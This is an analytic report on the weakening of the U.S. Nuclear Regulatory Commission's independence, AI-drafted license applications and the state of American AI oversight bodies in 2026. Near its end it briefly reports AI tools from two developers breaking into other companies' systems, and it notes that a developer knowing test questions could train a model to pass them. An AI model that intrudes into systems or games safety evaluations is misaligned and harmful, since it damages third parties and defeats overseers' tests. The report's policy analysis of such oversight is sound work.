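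Tracking radiation doses would be the quickest way to test the effect of ending ALARA. Companies measure workers' doses every year, so a rise in the average, or in the number of workers above 2 rem, would show up long before any extra cancers. The NRC could also count how often companies use the 10-rem option and publish each exception to the dose limit for the public.

The radiation proposal would make some of these signals harder to see. It would reduce what companies must report about their monitoring, and plants with releases below 25 millirem a year would keep their data for inspectors instead of sending it to the NRC. An NRC staff member quoted by ASNT (2026), a society for materials testing, said companies would still have to monitor and record releases down to zero. Sending the NRC this data each year would take them little extra work, and the public could see whether releases were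 rising.

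## Whether the regulator can still refuse

Several of the new rules replace fixed requirements with case-by-case judgments, so their safety depends on whether the NRC will turn down a company that falls short. It still has the legal power to do so, since only the commissioners, not the president or DOE, can issue a commercial reactor license. But a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 almost certainly lets the president fire a commissioner over a vote he disagrees with.

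### How control of the NRC changed

In February 2025, three months before the nuclear orders, President Trump extended White House review to the rules of all independent agencies. OIRA, which does these reviews, had checked other agencies' major rules for decades. NRC drafts now become public only after the agency and OIRA agree on them. Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that this had made the NRC's work less transparent. A person familiar with the reviews said OIRA wanted "no daylight between the White House and the NRC". OIRA has reviewed even routine measures, such as the annual fee rule and approvals of storage casks.

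By law, the president could remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 13, 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, to say that his position was terminated. Hanson had spoken out for the agency's independence and against cuts to the federal workforce. According to ProPublica, the stated reason was that organizations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), which reviews everyone who has served on the commission, reports that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before.

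Administration lawyers also took part in rewriting the rules. David Taggart, who came from DOE, replaced the NRC's general counsel and sits with DOE's Seth Cohen on the committee that steers the changes. According to ProPublica, NRC lawyers learned in October 2025 that two recent law graduates working for the White House would join them, and both names appear on the invitation to the regular rulemaking meetings. The White House says it sent "zero lawyers" to work on the rules. The invitation suggests that the two had some part in the work, but it doesn't show whether they changed anything.

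By August 2025, departures had left the commission with three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions. Trump filled the empty seats in December and made one of the new members, Ho Nieh, chairman in January 2026. Geiger's August 2026 list has three Republicans (Nieh, Douglas Weaver and David Wright) and two Democrats (Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano). Three of the five have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of commissioners historically. Nieh is the first former resident inspector to become a commissioner.

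Nieh's term lasts until June 2029 (NRC, *Ho Nieh*) and Weaver's until June 2031 (NRC, 2026). One term ends each year, and Democrats hold the next two to end, in 2027 and 2028. The law allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but a president can leave both seats empty, and the three Republicans could then run the agency by themselves.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The case that ended protection from dismissal was about a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 Trump fired one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping her would be "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, but the U.S. Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June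 29, 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials do it on the president's behalf. In his view, the president can answer to voters for their actions only with the power to fire them. Roberts found support for this in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 ruling about a postmaster. The 1935 court had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies or sues them.

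The Court did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC also writes binding rules, fines companies and decides who may run a reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of such commissions at will. The National Law Review notes that the dissent lists the NRC among the agencies affected. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from at-will removal because central banking has a distinct history dating to the country's first national banks. The NRC, which opened in 1975, has no comparable history.

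The majority also denied that independent agencies are free of politics, arguing that an agency shielded from the president becomes more obedient to Congress. The NRC's history gives this some support, since the agency cut back its inspections in 1998 to satisfy Congress. But the full Senate passed a much smaller budget cut than Senator Domenici had sought. A president can fire a commissioner by email, without first having to win over colleagues as a senator must to carry out a threat.

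Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that presidents would now control the broad powers Congress gave these agencies when it thought presidents could not direct them. Taking those powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. Gorsuch also noted that a 2026 regulation removed job protections from tens of thousands of positions below the agencies' leaders. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also affect judges who hear cases inside agencies. These could eventually include the judges on the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears public challenges to reactors.

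### Was the NRC ever independent?

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute thinks that people who mourn the NRC's independence misunderstand what that independence was. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, he points out that presidents have always chosen the commissioners and that the White House approves the agency's budget. Presidents have appointed commissioners to make rules stricter or looser, or to stop the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Congress has forced the agency to drop policies. Stein considers pressure from the president no more worrying than pressure from Congress.

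Stein's best example is from 2011, when four NRC commissioners wrote to President Obama's chief of staff that their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating the staff and the ACRS, the agency's outside safety experts. A Republican report suggested Jaczko had warned colleagues that their votes could look like a lack of support for the administration. The White House told the commission to seek outside help and quietly pressed Jaczko to resign, but the problem continued for another seven months.

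Stein argues that the NRC's real independence lies inside the agency. The staff evaluate an application, the ACRS gives a separate opinion and the commissioners decide. If one of them gives in to pressure, the others may not. Stein wrote the essay before the Supreme Court ruled.

This account is right about the past, but it makes the recent changes look more serious. All three of Stein's checks have weakened at once. The president can now fire the commissioners, some of the staff say they are afraid to object, and a pending rule would have the ACRS review fewer applications. The outcome of the Jaczko case also depended on four commissioners being able to send the White House a letter of complaint without risking their jobs. Commissioners who sent one today would know that the president might side with the chairman and fire them.

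Stein also complains that commissioners take 270 days on average to vote, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. Slow voting was no reason to end their protection from removal, because the old law already let a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency or neglect. Stein faults past presidents for never using that power.

Jud Mathews, a law professor at Penn State, gives the most direct answer to Stein, in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He accepts that independence was only one of several safeguards, but argues that losing it makes safety depend more on the rest while the NRC is already struggling with new technologies and a rewritten mission. He thinks accidents are now more likely unless others do more. His prediction is reasonable, but no evidence yet confirms it.

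### What still limits the president

Federal law still requires the NRC to find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety before it licenses a reactor, whatever the president wants, and opponents can challenge the license in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A president therefore cannot have the NRC adopt a convenient interpretation and expect the courts to accept it. Mathews warns that courts usually act after the agency has decided, and that judges are not nuclear engineers. They are better at finding legal errors than technical ones, such as a wrong estimate of fuel temperature.

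Congress controls the budget and can question commissioners in public. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* that Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and from January will lead the committees that oversee the NRC. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't restore commissioners' protection from dismissal by ordinary law. It could require more votes for a decision, an option the Congressional Research Service describes. If a reactor license needed four of the five votes, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. But the same rule would let two commissioners block any reactor, which would worsen the delays Stein complains about. The president could also veto the bill.

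The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) still criticizes the NRC in public. It warned in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026) that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could leave contradictions in the rules, and that dropping detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities.

The committee noted that the draft guidance doesn't make clear whether a company, when estimating how much harm its reactor could do to the surrounding area, must consider a sudden surge in the chain reaction that the shutdown system fails to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could be much worse than a loss of cooling. The committee also questioned the claim that following the older licensing rules automatically gives a reactor enough backup protection. It wrote that this is true of large water-cooled plants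 but not evidently true of new designs.

The NRC doesn't have to follow this advice. Under its November rule, the committee would review fewer applications, a change that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports, Newsroom America reports. A panel that reviews only unusual designs could still have written the July letter, since the letter is mostly about those. But such a panel would be less likely to notice a problem at an ordinary plant that has applied to run for longer.

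Insurers are another possible check. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to buy private insurance, and Mathews expects premiums to rise for companies that can't show they have analyzed their risks carefully. This pressure would apply less to test reactors under DOE, because the federal government covers the liability of DOE's contractors.

### Evidence that the NRC does what it is told

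The best-known evidence is Cohen's instruction to DOE colleagues in the summer of 2025 to assume that the NRC would do as they told it. The remark is evidence of what a DOE lawyer expected of the NRC, not of how the NRC behaved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, later told senators that Cohen had also predicted that the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" designs approved by DOE or the military. Wright testified that he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with that meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed it, and that Cohen had proposed that both agencies review a design at the same time.

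The staff's fear of speaking up is more worrying, because a refusal usually begins with an engineer who writes that something is wrong. One NRC official working on the rules told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike. Three officials separately compared working there to sitting in a pot of slowly boiling water. They spoke anonymously, and none described a suppressed safety finding. But an engineer who keeps quiet leaves no record, so outsiders would struggle to detect the problem.

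ProPublica also reports that NRC lawyers withdrew from a hearing before the licensing board, citing "limited resources". The judge said this had not happened in more than 20 years. The explanation may be true, since the agency had lost many people, and nothing links the withdrawal to the White House. But it left the judges without the staff's lawyers.

### Evidence that the NRC still decides for itself

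The radiation proposal of July 2026 is the strongest evidence that the NRC can still refuse DOE. DOE had been considering a higher public dose limit, and internal documents seen by ProPublica in March indicated that the NRC would probably adopt the looser standards. The NRC instead proposed to keep the existing limit and the linear no-threshold model.

The NRC did follow DOE on ALARA, the duty to reduce radiation doses below the limits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped that duty at DOE in January 2026, partly to "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's standards, according to a memo quoted by Camacho. Six months later, the NRC proposed to drop it too. The proposal would also loosen the exceptions to the public dose limit, giving reactor companies some of what they would have gained from a higher limit.

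Even the decision to keep the linear no-threshold model is weaker evidence of the NRC's independence than it seems. The order required the NRC only to reconsider the model, so the agency could keep it without disobeying. OIRA also reviewed the proposal before the public saw it. The NRC may have persuaded the White House to accept the model, or the White House may not have cared much about it once ALARA was being dropped.

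The licensing board's record on the Long Mott plant in Texas is also mixed. In January 2026 the board let an environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, argue that Dow's subsidiary had not shown it could pay to build and run the reactors. The board rejected the group's claims that the design broke the rules on containment and that the company had understated the environmental effects, according to Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026). The group withdrew another claim about containment. Opponents could still get a hearing, but the only challenge the board accepted was about money, and it did not stop the NRC from issuing the permit in November.

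Under the NRC's October 2026 rule, applicants whose designs DOE or the military has already authorized must still show that they meet NRC requirements, so the decision remains with the agency. The rule doesn't determine how closely reviewers will examine these designs. Burns told Camacho that the real test would be what the NRC does with them.

### Refusals before and after May 2025

The NRC's best-known licensing decisions since May 2025 have been approvals, including the three construction permits for advanced reactors. Geiger mentions new rules and faster work in describing the agency's transformation, but no rejected reactor. The staff finished reviewing Long Mott a month early. An NRC spokesperson quoted by August credited this to a core team of experts who worked closely with the applicant.

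The clearest delays, such as the one to the fusion rule, have come from White House review. The NRC itself has at least once postponed a change, on aircraft impacts, after public objections. Its count of serious enforcement actions barely changed in 2025.

The obvious comparison is the NRC's rejection of Oklo's application in January 2022, which left the company free to apply again. Such refusals were already uncommon, so their absence over 18 months proves little. If the old NRC would have refused one application in ten, it would still have approved three in a row 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). TerraPower and X-energy, which designed two of the three projects, had also worked with NRC staff on their applications for years and were unlikely to be refused.

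Another weakness of counting refusals is that they would become rarer if the requirements were loosened, even if every reviewer remained honest. Stein notes that the commissioners have no authority to withhold a license from a reactor that meets the requirements. If the White House gets the requirements loosened, it therefore doesn't have to interfere with any single application.

### Three causes of the change

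AI demand is only one reason the NRC has changed, and of those changes, it probably explains the loss of independence least. The table lists the main changes and their most likely causes.

| Change | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of NRC rules | Presidential control of all agencies | The February 2025 order covered every independent agency |
| Commissioners lose protection from dismissal | Presidential control of all agencies | The Supreme Court case was about the FTC |
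| New mission statement, lower fees, Part 53 | Reform by Congress | Laws of 2019 and 2024 required them |
| Looser mandatory hearings | Congress and the president | The rule cites both |
| 18-month deadline, rewrite of safety rules | The nuclear orders of May 2025 | AI was one of several stated reasons |
| Faster route for designs tested by DOE or the military | The nuclear orders of May 2025 | Serves AI data centers and military bases |

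Trump dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Few of those agencies had anything to do with electricity, so Hanson might well have lost his job, and the NRC might well have lost its independence, even if nobody had built a large AI data center.

Congress also began its reforms before the AI boom, though they are sometimes hard to separate from the president's program. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) cites both the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and the president's order of May 2025 as reasons, so the agency might have loosened mandatory hearings under any president.

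AI's demand for power matters most for the timetable. Acharya reports that Nieh has said soaring demand for power requires regulators to act faster. The link to AI is clearest in the route for designs that DOE or the military has tested. DOE has offered four of its sites for AI data centers with their own power supplies. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), advises data center developers that federal land is "the most viable path" to getting power between 2027 and 2030. A company could test a reactor there under DOE, then cite the results when it asks the NRC to license copies elsewhere. But the Army and the Air Force also want small reactors, and start-ups had long complained that they had nowhere to test their designs.

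These causes reinforce each other. The doctrine of presidential control gave the White House power over the NRC, and the demand for electricity gave it a reason to use that power to speed up reactor licensing. The power will remain even if the AI boom ends, and a later president could use it to slow licensing down.

### What would settle the question

The best test would be an application that the White House wants approved and the NRC's staff consider inadequate. If the three Republican commissioners refused it and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence that the agency can still refuse. A dissent from a Democrat who was going to be outvoted anyway would be much weaker evidence. If the president fired a commissioner soon after a vote against approval, or the commissioners approved a reactor against their staff's written advice without giving a technical reason, that would prove the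 critics right.

Smaller signs of whether the NRC can still refuse should appear sooner. The NRC could report each time it stops the 18-month clock because of an applicant's failings, and explain why. The first commercial application to rely on a DOE authorization will show how many questions the NRC's reviewers ask. Comparing the drafts the NRC sends to OIRA with the versions that come back would show what the White House changed.

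The count of refusals will also become informative as the NRC makes more decisions. It expects more than two dozen applications for small and advanced reactors in the coming years. If its earlier standards would have led it to refuse one in ten, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of approving 24 in a row under those standards. The count should include applications that companies withdrew after hard questions from the staff, because those withdrawals often amount to refusals.

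## Whether a smaller staff with AI tools can check the applications

The NRC can refuse a bad application only if someone on its staff notices what is wrong with it. The agency has lost several hundred employees since the start of 2025, many of them highly experienced, and it expects far more applications. Supporters of faster licensing hope AI can do some of the work that the smaller staff can't. Companies already use language models to draft safety documents, and NRC staff have started using them too.

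### Who left the NRC

ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. The losses were especially heavy in the reactor safety and nuclear materials safety teams, and among people with at least ten years' experience. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost 510 employees and hired 59 in 16 months, according to the Washington Examiner. If the two counts are comparable, the NRC lost another 67 people and hired two in about three months.

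In September, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published newer figures in *Nuclear Power*, which puts the net loss at about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had given the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had given 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses and had not used the other two powers. NRC officials told GAO they first needed to work out which skills the agency lacked. They planned to use a workforce planning tool for this, which the agency has delayed several times and now expects to finish by the end of 2026.

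A lack of money does not seem to be the main reason for the slow hiring. By June 30, three quarters of the way through the fiscal year, the NRC had committed 68 percent of its $929 million in fee-based funds.

The NRC expects two dozen or more reactor applications while it is also renewing licenses and rewriting its rules. Nieh told the Washington Examiner in June that the agency was about 120 people short of what it needed for the next fiscal year. He acknowledged that it had lost people with decades of experience, but said, "We're not at a point where we can't get the work done." One senator predicts in a hearing transcript from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that the NRC will do more licensing work, faster, with fewer staff.

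Nieh can point to six recent reviews that the NRC lists as finished between one and nine months early. But four of the six used only 6 to 13 percent fewer resources than planned. TerraPower's review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 percent fewer resources, so the staff did nearly as much work as planned in a shorter period. An agency can do that for a few important projects by putting more people on each one. It will be harder with two dozen applications and a smaller staff, although copies of approved designs should need less work.

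### How companies use AI to write applications

Several companies sell or use AI for licensing. Westinghouse has trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear records. Lloyd's Register and Microsoft are using OpenAI's models to help draft permit documents for nuclear technology at sea. Microsoft has worked with Idaho National Laboratory on a tool that writes engineering and safety analysis reports. Atomic Canyon, a start-up that works with two national laboratories, released an assistant for American nuclear plants in August. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's private watchdog, helped develop it.

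The most detailed test so far involved Gordian, a tool made by Everstar. Engineers gave it safety analyses written for the Department of Energy, including a preliminary one for a generic gas-cooled reactor, and asked it to turn them into a chapter of an NRC license application. For each step, experts had written instructions that required the model to cite its sources and check its own work. According to the Department of Energy (2026), Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks.

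Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert reviewer judged the chapter to be about as good as a first draft. Gordian had flagged information missing from its sources, but it had trouble distinguishing a safety limit, which a plant must not pass, from an operating range, where the plant normally runs. Confusing the two could hide how much margin the plant has.

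DOE announced how long the drafting took, but not how long the checking took or how many errors the expert found. DOE's estimate that AI could halve both writing and review times comes from a study of the technology's potential. The test is still relevant to real applications because the NRC's October 2026 rule lets companies reuse safety analyses they prepared for DOE, and Gordian converts such documents.

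### How the NRC uses AI

The NRC has moved more cautiously. It listed only four uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, while some federal departments listed hundreds, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said it had grouped many small projects and that most were still pilots. Its main tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot launched in August 2025 that uses an OpenAI model to answer questions based on NRC documents. In 2026 the NRC planned to extend AI to licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, in which staff check whether an application is complete enough to consider. It also planned to try AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own.

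By June, Sall was crediting AI with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). But AI cannot explain all of the NRC's recent speed. The agency approved Hermes 2 ahead of schedule in 2024, and its review of TerraPower's application was well under way when SimplifAI launched. To show how much time AI saves, the NRC would need to compare similar reviews done with and without it.

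AI could also help the NRC make better use of the information it already has. A model that searched every report available to the staff might have alerted an engineer to the valve failures that preceded the Three Mile Island accident, or to the rust-colored deposits at Davis-Besse.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory want to automate much more of the review. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes their analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications. They found that 95 percent of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no issue serious enough to block progress. They propose letting AI agents handle such exchanges, which they project would cut review time by 65 percent and labor by up to 77 percent.

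But NRC staff often learn whether a question is serious only by asking it. The 5 percent of exchanges that raised a blocking issue may be the most valuable part of the review, and an automated system would have to recognize them in advance. An evaluation of the Argonne system should therefore measure how many serious problems it would miss as well as how much time it would save.

### What engineers learn by writing a safety case

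In AI Now's critique of faster licensing, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf object that using these tools treats licensing as paperwork. To write a safety case, engineers have to list what could go wrong, decide how to prevent it and compare possible designs. British regulators require a company to show "effective understanding and control of the hazards". Guerra and Khlaaf fear that a company could submit a convincing safety case written by a model without understanding its own plant. They cite a Microsoft demonstration in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a nuclear license renewal application, and argue that anyone who needed to ask that would not be qualified to work on the license.

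Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that human reviewers would catch a model's mistakes. People tend to trust automated output, and a subtle error or omission is hard to spot in fluent text. Checking a draft thoroughly enough could take longer than writing it. They rely partly on a March 2025 NASA review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no good evidence that language models could write sound safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman also found no studies of how automation affected the people supervising it, and warned that the change "might set the human up to fail".

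Some of this evidence is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, and a study in which early 2025 tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. Models in late 2026 are far more capable. Gordian also worked from supplied documents and cited them, which makes invented facts less likely. Still, its confusion over safety limits was the kind of subtle mistake Guerra and Khlaaf warned about.

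Even if models became more accurate, a company's engineers would still need to understand the plant. They would have to run it and deal with events that even a flawless safety case did not cover. How much understanding they lose by using AI depends on which part of the work they hand over. Gordian reorganized analyses that human experts had written, so those experts had already done much of the thinking. If a company asked a model to identify the hazards and choose the defenses, its engineers would miss the work that teaches them most.

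AI could also make engineers think harder if they wrote the safety argument themselves and asked a model to find flaws in it, such as a missing hazard or an assumption that conflicts with another chapter. Graydon and Lehman doubted that a model trained to produce similar text could find new reasons why a safety argument was wrong. There is less reason for that doubt now that models can do much more than imitate documents, but someone would have to test them on real safety cases to know whether they can find such flaws.

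DOE and the NRC both say that experts will stay in charge. DOE's principle is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". FedScoop reports that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that the experts reviewing AI's work are "there with you the whole time". He also expects employees to bring their institutional knowledge to SimplifAI. But the NRC has lost many of its most experienced people, and AI could give those who remain more to read. If companies can draft a chapter in a day instead of a month, they can submit more documents and revise them more often.

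*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) raises the concern that AI could erode regulators' skills over the long term. A new NRC reviewer who starts by checking a model's summaries may never learn to find a problem in the original analysis. The agency has started an apprenticeship program for recent graduates and could protect against this by having them review some applications without AI.

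### The Idaho radiation report

A radiation report from Idaho National Laboratory shows why human review is not always enough. Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) argued for looser radiation rules in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*. They acknowledged the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "in developing and refining portions of this report". Five of the six authors were certified health physicists, and the team thanked 20 named people for reviewing drafts.

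One of those reviewers was Kathryn Higley, president of the congressionally chartered National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. She later criticized the report, telling ProPublica, "They fundamentally mistake the science." John Wagner, the lead author and head of the laboratory, replied that respected experts interpret the research differently and that the report was "intended to inform debate". Jack Devanney, who wants far less nuclear regulation, also criticized it, calling its style "early AI prose" and complaining that it treated the body's ability to repair DNA as only a possibility.

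In the abstract, Wagner and colleagues also write that studies have "consistently failed" to show significant harm below 10 rem at low dose rates, but in the executive summary they write that studies have "generally not" shown it. The abstract's stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the large studies of radiation workers that found cancer risk rising even at low doses.

None of this proves that Claude caused the problems. The acknowledgment doesn't identify which portions Claude worked on, and people have made the same arguments about radiation for decades without AI. Higley may have raised her objections to the draft, and the authors may have rejected them. In that case the process around the model would have failed, because she found the problem but could not make anyone fix it.

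The lack of a firm check became more serious because internal DOE documents cited the report to argue for changing dose rules and, according to ProPublica's sources, DOE had excluded its own radiation health experts from the discussions. Verma and Williams want people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work. The Idaho authors did declare it, but a more useful declaration would identify what the model wrote and who checked it against the original studies.

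### Planted-error trials

To test the claim that AI-assisted staff can check applications, the NRC could plant errors in one. Engineers would take a completed safety analysis and add mistakes, such as a wrong temperature limit, a missing hazard or two chapters with conflicting assumptions. Some reviewers would use AI and others would not, and neither group would know how many errors there were. The NRC would then compare how many errors each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took.

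If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors working alone and 90 percent with AI, such a trial would need about 200 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need many reviewers, since some are much better than others. The test documents should be unpublished, because the correct versions of published documents might be in a model's training data.

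DOE plans to give Gordian's work a confidence grade and to build an AI reviewer that checks documents against NRC guidance. These checks could catch missing sections and inconsistencies. But a document can follow the guidance and still overlook a hazard, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. The trial should therefore include AI-written drafts and errors that no checklist covers.

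A second trial could test whether engineers understand a safety case less well when a model drafts it for them. One team would write a safety case and another would edit an AI draft of the same case. Examiners would then question both teams without their tools, asking what would happen if a pump failed or the fuel ran hotter than expected. If the editors did as well as the writers, Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection would be much weaker. If they did worse, the NRC would have reason to question a company's engineers in person before accepting an application written with AI.

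## How AI oversight bodies have fared under the same demand for speed

The NRC has lost many of the people who check applications, but a company still cannot run a commercial reactor without an NRC license. No American agency licenses AI models, so a developer can train and release one without asking the government. Most of the bodies that test models can do so only with developers' permission. The table shows who directs the main overseers in December 2026, what they can require and who pays for them.

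| Body | Who directs it | What it can require | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the US testing center | Commerce Department | Nothing | $10 million a year from Congress |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | The president, through the Secretary of War | Nothing, since developers volunteer | Defense budget |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Commissioners whom the president can fire | Documents and testimony, and it can sue | Congress and merger filing fees |
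| California | The governor's emergency office and the attorney general | Safety plans and incident reports, on pain of fines | State budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry | Nothing | About $80 million a year from the government |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents, fixes and, if necessary, withdrawal of a model | EU budget |

### The American testing center

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

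CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. The NRC's fee-based funds are more than 90 times CAISSI's budget. If each CAISSI employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for the computing power that testing requires.

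The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more influence and money. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change because the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing them.

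The center is still operating. In October the data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Working with companies is a sensible way to do more with a small budget. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so the center is getting help from a company with a stake in the results.

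### Voluntary tests for hacking ability

National security agencies run the newest federal testing program. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs them to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The director of the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

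Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The company can release its model even if the NSA is unsatisfied after 30 days, whereas the NRC can still refuse a license after 18 months.

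The administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. In September the White House had still not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and attackers might learn from them. But officials could explain what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

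In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu would have federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards already gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a public second opinion of this kind.

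Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organizations that get powerful models early so they can fix weaknesses in their own systems. Without published criteria, a hospital or utility that the government leaves out can't tell why.

### The task force and the FTC

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. National intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). He has also asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. None of these measures gives the task force power over a model's release.

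The FTC has legal powers and has begun to use them on AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

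This is the strongest federal action against AI developers so far, but it comes from the FTC, which the president controls. The president can fire its commissioners at will, and its chairman now also helps lead the president's task force. An investigation could therefore end or grow depending on whether the president likes the company. The FTC's usual tools also work best after the fact. It can sue a company for deceiving customers about safety, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

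### Bills for mandatory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed mandatory testing by DOE. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part in DOE's testing program and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). DOE would test for risks such as deception, loss of human control and use by foreign adversaries.

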